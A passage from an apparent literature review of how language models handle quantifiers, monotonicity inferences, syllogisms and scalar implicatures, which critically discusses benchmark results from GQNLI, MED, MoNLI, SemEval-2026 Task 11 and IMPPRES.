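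Newer models have been tested on GQNLI mainly in translation. In *COLE*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on a French benchmark of 23 tasks, one of them a machine translation of GQNLI. GPT-5 mini came first with an average of 70%, but an average over 23 tasks is a poor measure of how well a model handles quantifiers. The French test split has only 30 items, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The 42.7% figure therefore describes fine-tuned models from 2022 and should not be used to judge current ones.

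### Checking a sentence against a list of facts

A cleaner test of a quantifier gives the model a complete list of facts and asks whether a sentence is true of it. If Ann, Ben and Cleo are the only musicians and Ann and Ben are painters, "most musicians are painters" is true, regardless of what the reader knows about musicians in general. Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues (2023), in *Not all quantifiers are equal*, used a program to generate such lists. For each sentence, the program chose "true" or "false", then drew random lists until one gave that answer, so a model that always answered "false" would score 50%.

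Flan-T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 72,000 items with 8 to 14 people each. ChatGPT was tested without fine-tuning on an easier version with 3 to 6 people, once with a standard prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt that included a worked example.

| Quantifier | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | ChatGPT, standard | ChatGPT, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least k | 94.2% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
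| less than k | 95.1% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| more than k | 94.9% | 82.6% | 75.9% |
| at most k | 96.6% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| exactly k | 90.8% | 68.1% | 70.1% |
| some | 92.2% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| all | 91.4% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| most | 90.4% | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| few | 91.1% | 44.4% | 43.2% |

After fine-tuning, accuracy on the nine quantifiers differed by about six points at most, and was lowest for "most". Accuracy fell only slightly when the test used larger numbers than the training items, so the model had learned more than a list of particular numbers. But every sentence followed the same few templates, so the results may not carry over to ordinary prose.

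ChatGPT judged "at least" correctly 84% of the time but "less than" only 48.5% of the time, even though the two are opposites. "Less than three musicians are painters" is true exactly when "at least three musicians are painters" is false, so ChatGPT could have scored 84% on "less than" by reversing its "at least" answers. "More than" and "at most" are opposites in the same way, and their scores differed by 40 points. Poor counting can't explain these gaps, because both members of a pair require the same count.

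Madusanka and colleagues found that the models answered "false" too often when a quantifier set an upper limit. They suggest that this is partly due to background knowledge, since "less than five artists are engineers" is false in the real world, where there are many more. This is plausible, but always answering "false" would still have scored 50%, so something else must have pushed "at most" down to 43%. They also suggest that people find such quantifiers harder to process and that models pick up this difficulty from human text. This is less convincing, because writers don't use a sentence with the opposite meaning just because it takes longer to read.

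ChatGPT scored 62.3% overall both with and without written reasoning. This result may not apply to reasoning models trained to check their steps. ChatGPT was a 2023 model imitating a single worked example, and its explanations were often incoherent even when its answer was right.

French data from 2026 point to another difficulty with wording. In *Q-COMP*, Sun and Venant described six linked shapes and asked models, including GPT-4o and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which shapes fitted a description such as "triangle connected to all the squares". They treated "plusieurs" (several) and "au moins deux" (at least two) as synonyms, but report specific difficulties with "plusieurs", as well as with "tous" (all) and "aucun" (no). Either the models handled the same condition differently when the wording changed, or they took "plusieurs" to mean more than two, as some speakers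 might, and were wrong only by the researchers' definition.

### Do larger models get worse at "few"?

The best-known claim about "few" is that larger models understand it less well. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) made it in *Rarely a problem?* after testing 22 models from 2019 to 2022, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two possible next words. After "Most postmen carry", a model was correct if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil". After "Few postmen carry", it was correct if it gave "oil" the higher probability, because it is false that few postmen carry mail.

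The 960 sentences also covered similar expressions, such as "almost all", "hardly any", "often" and "rarely". Accuracy after the "most" group rose from 91.7% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 97.5% in the largest, while accuracy after the "few" group fell from 9.2% to 3.8%. The other model families showed much the same trend. No model chose correctly after both quantifiers in more than 5% of cases.

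Michaelov and Bergen acknowledged that a model has good reason to predict "crops" after "Few farmers grow", because although "Few farmers grow crops" is false, the sentence might continue "in the winter". They repeated the test with a full stop after the word. Scores rose a little, to 6.7% for the largest GPT-3 model, and larger models still did worse on the whole.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, rescored the same probabilities. The choice of "oil" is arbitrary because postmen also rarely carry fish, and a model can expect an unusual word after "few" without expecting "oil". Gupta also removed the quantifier from the sentences, and the accuracy curves looked almost the same, so the original score mostly measured how strongly a model associates postmen with mail.

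Gupta's alternative keeps the word fixed and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "few" than after "most", and "oil" should be more probable after "few". Two hypothetical models show how much the measures can differ.

| Model | After "Most postmen carry" | After "Few postmen carry" | Michaelov and Bergen's score for "few" | Gupta's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ignores the quantifier | mail 2%, oil 3% | mail 2%, oil 3% | correct | no credit |
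| Large, responds to the quantifier | mail 40%, oil 0.1% | mail 20%, oil 0.4% | wrong | correct for both words |

The small model gets "few" right only because it hasn't learned what postmen carry. As models learn such facts, they lose these accidental correct answers, and the score falls even if they process "few" better.

Larger models did better on Gupta's measure, and the largest GPT-3 model scored highest, at about 61%. Gupta takes this to mean that the predictions fail to reflect the quantifier's meaning for a majority of sentences, but a score of 61% means that they succeed for a majority. It is more informative to compare the score with the roughly 50% that a model would get if quantifiers shifted its predictions at random, and the score is not far above that.

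Gupta then compared sentences containing each quantifier with the same sentences without it. Larger models adjusted better for "few" but worse for "most", which Gupta presents as a new case of performance falling with size. The test relies on the doubtful assumption that "mail" should be more probable after "Most postmen carry" than after "Postmen carry". The generic "Postmen carry mail" already expresses what is typical of postmen, and adding "most" draws attention to exceptions, so a good model could reasonably find "mail" less likely.

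Gupta's objection defeats the claim that larger models understand "few" less well. Still, models up to GPT-3 responded weakly to quantifiers when predicting the next word, and typical associations dominated their predictions. People briefly show a similar pattern. In the 2010 experiment that supplied the sentences, readers' brain responses indicated that they expected "crops" more than "worms" even after "few farmers grow", although they judged the finished sentence less plausible. A test of next-word prediction may therefore resemble a reader's first expectation more than a considered answer. Neither study included a direct question, such as whether few postmen carry mail, or a current chat or reasoning model.

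### Turning "some apples" into a range of percentages

Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, estimate what share a speaker probably has in mind when using a vague quantifier. Their method, PRESQUE, uses an NLI model to convert the quantifier into percentages.

Li and colleagues use the simplest approach as a baseline. They ask the NLI model whether "some apples are red" entails "30% of apples are red", repeat this for other percentages, and keep those with the highest entailment scores. This approach is flawed because "some" does not entail any particular percentage, so the strictly correct label is never "entailment".

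PRESQUE reverses the direction and asks whether "30% of apples are red" entails "some apples are red". It does the same for the other quantifiers and treats the scores as the probabilities that a speaker who knows the percentage would choose each word. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a percentage p for a listener who hears the quantifier q:

P(p | q) ∝ P(q | p) × P(p)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(p) is the probability of the percentage p before the listener hears the quantifier. A small example with strict entailment shows why this helps. Suppose the speaker can choose only "some", "most" or "all", and the share of red apples is 30%, 70% or 100%, each equally likely beforehand.

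| Share of red apples | True quantifiers | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Listener's probability after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | some | 1 | 55% |
| 70% | some, most | 1/2 | 27% |
| 100% | some, most, all | 1/3 | 18% |

"Some" is true in all three cases, but it now points towards the lowest share, because a speaker with a higher share in mind could have used other words. The full PRESQUE method uses the model's graded scores, a longer list of quantifiers and finer steps, and calculates P(p) partly from how common each quantifier is. It then takes the best-scoring percentages that form an unbroken range. For "some kites are made of plastic", the baseline gave 80–100% and PRESQUE gave 10–50%; 62% of human judges preferred the PRESQUE range. For "most owls live in forests", however, 66% preferred the baseline's 80–100% to PRESQUE's 60–100%.

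To test the method on real text, Li and colleagues built QuRe, a set of 744 sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators replaced a percentage in each sentence with one of 15 quantifiers. In a sentence about a neighbourhood's population, for example, "4% Hispanic" became "few Hispanic". The model had to recover the percentage. The percentages replaced with "few" averaged 7%, those replaced with "some" averaged 23%, and those replaced with "most" averaged 69%. The average for "all" was 89%, although by the set definition "all" is false below 100%.

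With RoBERTa-large, PRESQUE's top prediction fell within the correct range in 25.1% of sentences, compared with 24.0% for the baseline and 7.9% for random scores. Its score for overlap between the predicted and correct ranges was 26.3, up from the baseline's 21.7, a relative gain that the researchers report as a "20%" improvement. The scores are low partly because only the quantifier indicated the percentage in half of the sentences, and a reader cannot reliably recover "4%" from "few". Annotators also often disagreed about which quantifier to use (Fleiss' kappa was 0.37).

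### Describing a picture with "most" or "many"

Asking models to choose a quantifier gives a more direct comparison with speakers. Montero and colleagues showed 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. The participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most", or the equivalent words in Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian or Catalan, to complete a sentence about the squares. The researchers gave the same task to two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, and three other models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2.

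Everyone also estimated the percentage of squares. These estimates help distinguish a model that answers "some" for 80 squares because it misjudged the picture from one that uses the word unusually. The reasoning models estimated well, but the other three tended to underestimate when more than half of the shapes were squares. The researchers then compared each choice of quantifier with the accompanying estimate to reduce the effect of perceptual errors.

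GPT-4o misused "most" even by its own estimates. "Most" requires more than 50%, but GPT-4o chose it at almost every percentage, and the middle half of its uses lay between 40% and 70%. In English, Gemma 3 did not reliably use "most" for larger shares than "many". The reasoning model o4-mini put the four quantifiers in the same order as people generally did, from "a few" up to "most". GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many" and used "some" instead.

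Even the reasoning models used the words for different shares than people did. People's use of "most" peaked at 91–100% in every language, while the two reasoning models' use peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%. The middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the reasoning models.

"Most" is true at 55%, so a model that says it there satisfies the definition, and not all of this should count as error. The options also pushed people towards "most" at the top of the scale, because "all" and "almost all" were not available and "most" was the strongest word left for 95 squares.

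The spread of the answers is harder to interpret. Montero and colleagues ran each model 40 times per language to match the 40 speakers, with randomness set to its minimum where the model allowed it. The speakers may each understand "many" slightly differently, but the runs all come from one system, so the model's range would probably be narrower even if it used the word as a typical speaker does. The difference in where the ranges lie is better evidence that the models use "many" differently from speakers.

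## Inferences within and across quantified sentences

A quantifier also determines whether another word in its sentence can be replaced with a more general or more specific one while keeping the sentence true. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", because dogs are animals. With "all", the noun can instead be made more specific, so "all animals need water" implies "all dogs need water". Linguists call this property monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if a more general word preserves truth there, and downward monotone if a more specific word does.

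A true sentence with "all" stays true when we narrow the noun after "all" or broaden the rest of the sentence. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* with "All workers joined for a French dinner". This sentence implies that all new workers joined for a French dinner, and also that all workers joined for a dinner.

| Quantifier | Noun | Rest of the sentence | Example of a valid step |
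|---|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward | "Some dogs bark loudly" yields "some animals bark" |
| all | downward | upward | "All dogs bark loudly" yields "all small dogs bark" |
| no | downward | downward | "No dogs bark" yields "no small dogs bark loudly" |
| most | neither | upward | "Most dogs bark loudly" yields "most dogs bark" |

Replacing the noun after "most" with a more specific or more general one can make a true sentence false. In a kennel with ten dogs, where six bark and the four small ones are silent, "most dogs bark" is true but "most small dogs bark" is false. If the kennel also has ten silent cats, "most animals bark" is false too, since only six of the twenty animals bark.

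Words that reverse the direction of an inference can cancel each other out. One of Yanaka and colleagues' test items pairs the premise "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" with the conclusion "Every cook who is not a man ran." Working out whether the conclusion follows takes three steps.

1. "Man" is more general than "tall man".
2. "Not" reverses the direction, so "cook who is not a man" is more specific than "cook who is not a tall man". It leaves out the short men.
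3. The noun position of "every" is downward, so it allows the more specific description, and the conclusion follows.

Two reversals make the position of "tall man" upward again, so a model that only checks whether the sentence contains a reversing word would get this item wrong.

### Models that reason in one direction

Yanaka and colleagues built a test of such inferences called MED, with 5,382 pairs of sentences. About three quarters came from online workers, who made a marked phrase in a sentence more specific, and the rest came from linguistics publications and older test sets. For the workers' pairs, a program computed the correct label from the monotonicity of the phrase's position, and three people then judged each pair. The researchers kept only the 22% of the 15,339 candidates on which all three people agreed with the program. Some of the rejected pairs were ungrammatical, but people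 also hesitate over inferences that are logically valid. For instance, "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but few people would naturally draw that conclusion. MED therefore leaves out many items on which ordinary speakers and logicians might disagree.

The researchers tested BERT on MED twice, first after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI and then after adding *HELP* (2019), a training set by the same group, to the MultiNLI data. To make HELP, a program replaced words in existing sentences with more general or more specific ones, or dropped a modifier, and computed the labels. The program produced about 36,000 pairs, including 21,192 downward and 7,784 upward ones. The researchers judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural.

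| Training data for BERT | Upward items | Downward items | Upward items with two reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 28.7% |

MED has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 22.8% on downward items means that the model usually gave the opposite of the correct answer, as it would if it treated most positions as upward. Training on MultiNLI would do little to prevent this error, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among its roughly 392,000 training pairs.

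Training on HELP raised BERT's accuracy on downward items by more than 47 points but lowered it by about 45 points on the 240 items with two reversals. The earlier score of 74.2% on these items probably didn't reflect understanding, because a model that treats every position as upward gets them right by accident. BERT seems to have learned from HELP that certain words reverse the direction of inference, but not that two of them restore it.

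Yanaka and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on between 50 and 5,000 examples of a single direction. As the number of upward examples grew, accuracy rose on upward items and fell on downward ones. Training on downward examples had the opposite effect. These results are weaker evidence of a limitation than the failure on two reversals, because if every training example allows a more general word, the data contain no evidence that other sentences work differently. The model that failed on two reversals had been trained on both directions.

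All the models that Yanaka and colleagues tested failed on the same 394 items, 148 of which were downward inferences with "few". When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers, so it evidently wasn't using the word. MED treats both positions of "few" as downward, which is right if "few" means a number below some fixed limit. If it means a small share, the noun position is not downward. For example, if 5 of 20 dogs bark and those 5 are the only puppies, then few of the dogs bark but all of the puppies do.

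These results come from a 2018 encoder and several older networks, so they don't show how chat models handle the same inferences. A 2023 study examined that using MED items.

### Following the inference inside a network

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces a narrower test of whether a model that gives the right answers also works them out in the right way. Its dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 sentence pairs, each made by replacing one noun in a sentence from SNLI. Half the pairs are entailments and half are neutral. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the sentence about flowers entails the one about plants.

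After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on the pairs with it. The model handled the same kinds of noun well in positive sentences but ignored the "not" in negative ones. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 pairs with a negation in both sentences, to the training data hardly changed the result.

Fine-tuning BERT on MoNLI's negated pairs raised its accuracy on such pairs to 90.0%, while its accuracy on SNLI stayed almost the same. The training and test pairs involved different nouns, so BERT can't have memorised which noun pairs to reverse. It was trained on sentences about people, instruments and food, among other things, and tested on sentences about dogs, buildings and balls.

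A simple procedure solves every item in MoNLI. It determines which of the two nouns is more general, stores the result, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for that stored result in the fine-tuned model by swapping internal vectors between items. One item might go from "not … trees" to "not … elms", where the premise has the more general noun and the correct answer is "entailment". Another might go from "pugs" to "dogs", where the premise has the more specific noun. They ran the model on the elms item but replaced one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from the pugs item. If that vector stores the relation between the nouns, the model should now answer "neutral", because the relation has been reversed while the "not" remains. Swapping vectors between two items with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged.

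They chose the most promising of 36 locations, which was the vector for the changed noun of the hypothesis in the third of BERT's twelve layers. They made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of items, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items within which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 items would have been less than 10⁻⁸.

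This is the kind of causal evidence that Padmanabhan and colleagues' study of "all", "some" and generics in Qwen3-VL lacked. Still, the largest group is less than 4% of MoNLI and contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. The model may use other locations for other items, and the researchers tested only one location in full. The evidence shows that BERT follows the procedure for some items, but we don't know how it gets the others right.

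The procedure is also simpler than general reasoning with quantifiers. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) points out that "not" is the only reversing word in MoNLI's downward items, whereas MED also includes quantifiers. A model can therefore solve MoNLI without handling the two positions of "all" differently or treating two reversals as cancelling out.

### Putting two premises together

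A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each relating two groups by "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". The premises share one group, and the conclusion relates the other two. In a monotonicity item, the reader has to already know facts such as that dogs are animals, whereas a syllogism states them in a premise.

These two examples use the same groups:

| | Valid | Invalid |
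|---|---|---|
| Premise | All diamonds are gems. | All diamonds are gems. |
| Premise | Some diamonds are transparent. | Some gems are transparent. |
| Conclusion | Some gems are transparent. | Some diamonds are transparent. |

The valid argument uses the same upward step as before. The premise that diamonds are gems lets us replace "diamonds" with the more general "gems" after "some". The invalid argument fails because the transparent gems might all be sapphires. Its conclusion is true in reality, but the premises don't guarantee it.

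The invalid argument would look valid to a reader who made the common mistake of taking "all diamonds are gems" to mean that all gems are diamonds as well. Any transparent gem would then be a transparent diamond, and the conclusion would follow. But an "all" sentence can't be reversed this way. For example, all the blocks on the table may be red while other red things in the room are not blocks.

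The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated a similar mistake with cards in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to choose the 3 than the 7. Turning over the 3 would help only if the rule also required every card with a 3 to have a D.

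In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave language models new versions of this task. For a later version of the paper, they tested people and five models from 2022 and 2023. The models were generally more accurate than the people and made fewer errors of the kind Wason described. People and three of the models, including GPT-3.5, did significantly better when the rule was realistic, such as one requiring skydivers to have a parachute, than when it linked unrelated things. The models' exact pattern of errors depended on how the researchers scored the answers, so the comparison of error types is less reliable than the advantage for realistic rules.

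### Accepting an argument because its conclusion is true

Familiar content can also mislead. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. To measure this effect, a test needs all four combinations of validity and believability:

| Argument | Correct answer | Answer from belief alone |
|---|---|---|
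| All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | valid | valid |
| All animals are mammals. All mammals are dogs. So all animals are dogs. | valid | invalid |
| All dogs are animals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are mammals. | invalid | valid |
| All dogs are animals. All cats are animals. So all dogs are cats. | invalid | invalid |

Someone who ignores the premises and asks only whether the conclusion is true gets two of the four right. A test of ordinary true statements would miss the problem, because judging by belief would too often give the same answer as judging by validity.

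Lampinen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of four arguments on this plan and had the models answer directly, with "valid" or "invalid". People and all five models were significantly more accurate when belief supported the correct answer. The main error for both was accepting arguments with believable conclusions whether or not they were valid. Most were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable.

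The effect was much weaker on easier problems. People and models nearly always completed "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are …" with the logical answer, "bigger than seas". False premises alone are therefore not enough to make a model reason incorrectly, and belief seems to matter more when the logic is harder.

The accuracy figures for syllogisms also depend on how answers are scored. Lampinen and colleagues scored each answer by how much the question raised its probability compared with a prompt that contained no question. When they used the plain probabilities instead, several models classified every argument as valid. This is an answer bias, so those results don't show whether believability affected the models' judgements. The models that varied their answers still favoured believable conclusions.

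Balappanawar and colleagues later reported that the effect also occurs with various inference rules of propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if" (2025, cited in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 2025).

### When nothing follows

Producing a conclusion is harder than judging one. Each of the two premises can be any of four kinds of statement, and the groups can be arranged in four ways, which gives 64 possible pairs of premises. In 27 of these pairs, a conclusion follows about the two groups that the premises don't share, and for the other 37 the correct answer is "nothing follows".

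*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on all 64 pairs of syllogistic premises, using 30 sets of terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. The models were prompted to think step by step and choose from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Their answers were compared with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment. On the 27 pairs that have a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The largest model did slightly worse than the next largest.

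On the other 37, the models almost never chose "nothing follows", so their accuracy was close to zero. If we count all 64 pairs equally, the best model's accuracy falls to roughly 32%. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of six studies in which people were right on about 45% of the pairs with a conclusion and 41% of the pairs without one. Eisape and colleagues' finding that the larger models are more logical than people therefore holds only for pairs with a conclusion.

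The near-zero score may partly reflect the method. Eisape and colleagues note that the problem was especially severe with their step-by-step prompt and that another procedure could get the models to give the missing answer. The models also had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers cut off each response after 75 tokens (short pieces of text), leaving little room for reasoning.

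The models also made some of the mistakes that people make most confidently. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. But an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The conclusion would follow if all chemists were bakers, so people may be reversing the second premise. Or they may be copying the word "no" from the first. Only 3% of people gave the answer that Eisape and colleagues count as correct, "some chemists are not artists", which follows only if there is at least one baker.

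Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the same kind of task to Meta's LLaMA models and the smaller Pythia models. In the believable items, the premises were true statements about related groups, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. In the unbelievable items, the correct conclusion was false in reality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The models had a step-by-step prompt in all rows except those for examples and fine-tuning.

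| | Conclusion follows, believable | Conclusion follows, unbelievable | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (meta-analysis) | 44.6% | – | 41.0% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 70.7% | 52.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, five examples of the same form | 77.2% | 73.1% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned on syllogisms | 94.9% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.2% | 64.8% | 30.3% |
| LLaMA-3 70B, instruction-tuned | 54.4% | 57.4% | 32.5% |

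The base 8B model answered "nothing follows" less often than the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine options. Giving it five solved examples with exactly the same form, all with the answer "nothing follows", did not help, but training it to follow instructions did. That training also improved this model's accuracy on the other problems, though it lowered the other models' accuracy on them.

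Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the basic model relied on the quantifiers in the premises. Atmosphere theory, an old psychological theory, holds that people prefer conclusions that resemble the premises, so two premises with "all" suggest a conclusion with "all". The theory predicted 83% of the model's errors when no valid conclusion followed, and 92% of its correct answers when one did. It never predicts "nothing follows", which would explain why the model so rarely gave that answer. This fit does not prove that the model uses the rule, since other heuristics could lead to the same answers.

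Fine-tuning largely removed both the avoidance and the belief effect. The training items used invented words, so the model could not learn to favour familiar facts. But it had seen all 64 forms, and may have learned the right answer for each one without learning a general method. When the researchers replaced one "all" premise with a chain of two or three, accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 94% with three and 85% with four. Without fine-tuning, the model scored only 32% with four premises.

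The fine-tuned Pythia model's high scores are less meaningful, because a response counted as correct if it contained at least one correct answer. Pythia got 94% of the "nothing follows" items right, but in 70% of its responses on the believable items it contradicted itself by giving "nothing follows" together with another conclusion. The fine-tuned LLaMA model never did this.

### The 2026 SemEval task

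SemEval is a yearly series of shared tests for which teams build competing systems. SemEval-2026 Task 11 was designed to find out how models can learn to reason independently of content. It covered 12 languages, and some parts added irrelevant premises (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*). In the English part, systems judged whether each of 960 syllogisms was valid (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*). The syllogisms were balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. The main score rewarded accuracy and a low content effect, meaning that believability had little influence on the answers.

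Small models still had difficulty with these inferences on their own. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports limited ability and a high content effect for Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The model was more useful when it only translated the sentences into formulas and a logic program did the inference. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), training small models on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation reduced the content effect, but the best of them scored only 27.80%.

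Training on syllogisms without familiar content greatly improved accuracy on arguments about familiar things. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the names of real things, and the model reached 96.34% accuracy in English. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained with invented words.

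The system of Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100.0 on the English part. It used text-matching rules and a language model to identify the form of each syllogism, then looked that form up in a table of the 24 that are valid in traditional logic. (The 24 are complete arguments with the groups in a fixed order in the conclusion, whereas the 27 above are pairs of premises, with either order allowed.) The result shows that the English part is easy once a system has identified the form correctly. It doesn't measure a language model's ability to infer, because the system took every judgment of validity from the table.

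Small differences between the best systems may mean little. The UFAL-CUNI team found that the main score is very sensitive and that, with so few test items, it can heavily penalise a system that is accurate and has a low content effect.

These scores come from small models and from systems that combine language models with logic programs or lookup tables, so they don't show how often a current frontier reasoning model, working alone, accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. But they show that a seven-billion-parameter model can learn to judge nearly all such syllogisms correctly, which makes the failures of PaLM 2 and the untrained LLaMA models in 2023 and 2024 poor evidence about what newer models can do.

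## When "some" suggests "not all"

In the syllogism tests, a statement with "some" counts as true even when the same statement with "all" is true. In conversation, though, a listener who hears "some of the blocks are red" usually concludes that not all are. Linguists call this conclusion a scalar implicature. "Some" and "all" belong to a scale of weaker and stronger words, and a speaker who chooses the weaker word suggests that the statement would be false with the stronger one.

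### How the inference works

The standard explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, and Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, give a short version of it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The speaker said "some of the blocks are red" and left it at that.
2. "All of the blocks are red" was available and would have been more informative, because "all" entails "some" and not the other way round.
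3. The speaker is cooperative, and so makes the most informative true statement they can.
4. Therefore the speaker does not know that all of the blocks are red.
5. The speaker is informed, and so would know if all of the blocks were red.
6. Therefore not all of the blocks are red.

If any premise fails, the listener has no reason to conclude "not all", although the sentence with "some" may still be true.

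| Case | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| "Some of the blocks are red. In fact, all of them are." | The speaker did not leave it at "some". |
| "I need one red block. Are there any?" "Yes, some of them are red." | "All" would not have told the listener anything more that they needed. |
| A quizmaster says "some of the blocks are red" and wants the players to guess how many. | The speaker is deliberately holding information back. |
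| "Some of the blocks are red. I haven't looked at the rest." | The speaker doesn't know whether all of them are red. |

A speaker can't withdraw an entailment in this way. "Some of the blocks are red. In fact, none of them are" is a contradiction, because "some" entails that at least one block is red. So a simple way to tell an implicature from an entailment is to check whether a speaker can withdraw the conclusion without contradiction.

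### Two sets of labels

The implicature changes the correct answers in a test. A premise with "some" leaves "all" open if "some" means "at least one", but rules it out if "some" means "some but not all". Jeretič and colleagues' test, IMPPRES, therefore gives each such pair of premise and hypothesis two labels, one for each reading.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal reading | Reading with the implicature |
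|---|---|---|---|
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |

The last row is the oddest because Grice's argument requires a speaker to say "some", and here the speaker says only "all". The label "contradiction" is correct only if the reader adds "but not all" to the hypothesis, even though nobody has said the hypothesis.

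A program filled templates to produce 100 sets of twelve sentence pairs for "some" and "all". In six pairs of each set, the correct label depends on whether the sentences are read literally or with the implicature. The other six are controls, such as "all" followed by "none", which is a contradiction on both readings. Jeretič and colleagues gave these pairs to a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which labelled the controls almost perfectly. On the other pairs, 55% of its labels fitted the reading with the implicature, 36% fitted the literal reading and 9% fitted neither. Its labels fitted the reading with the implicature more often when "some" was in the premise than when it was in the hypothesis. This makes sense because the premise is closer to something a speaker has said.

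BERT probably did not learn the implicature from MultiNLI. Three experts in semantics examined 200 pairs from the corpus, and at least two of them agreed on only three cases of implicature, none of which involved "some" and "all". BERT more likely learned it from the ordinary text it was first trained on.

The result did not extend to other scales. BERT treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and", so it labelled the pairs as entailments in both directions. A model has to represent "excellent" as stronger than "good" before it can infer anything from a speaker's choice of the weaker word. These findings are for a 2018 encoder, but the two sets of labels are still in use, including in one of the 2026 studies below.

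### Weaker and stronger implicatures

People draw this inference more readily for some pairs of words than for others. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", whereas "the soup is warm" only weakly suggests that the soup is not hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. Testing whether a model reproduces it is a harder test than using "some" and "all" alone, because a model that has only learned to add "not" to the stronger word would do so equally often for every pair.

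Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with seven billion parameters, on 60 word pairs with 100 sentences for each pair. One method compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations. After "The movie is good", the model passed if it gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent". In the other method, Cho asked the model which conclusion it could draw, and the model either judged each sentence separately or chose between the two.

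The same models mostly scored lower with probabilities than with questions, and the correlations between the two methods were generally weak, at about 0.10 to 0.25. The probability scores may be low because the sentence with "not" is longer, which tends to make it less probable whatever the model has understood.

When the Qwen2 models chose between two sentences, their accuracy was often close to 100%. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt, it was practically the same for every word pair, showing no sign of scalar diversity. The sentence with the implicature was always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would have scored 100%. The same models did distinguish between word pairs when they judged one sentence at a time, which suggests that the choice format hid this sensitivity. The format also gave a literal reader no correct answer, since "The movie is good"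 entails neither that the movie is excellent nor that it isn't.

Newer models have long overtaken these small ones. The study is more useful as a warning about methods, because the same Qwen2 model could look sensitive or insensitive to the differences between words depending on the format.

### Taking the suggestion back

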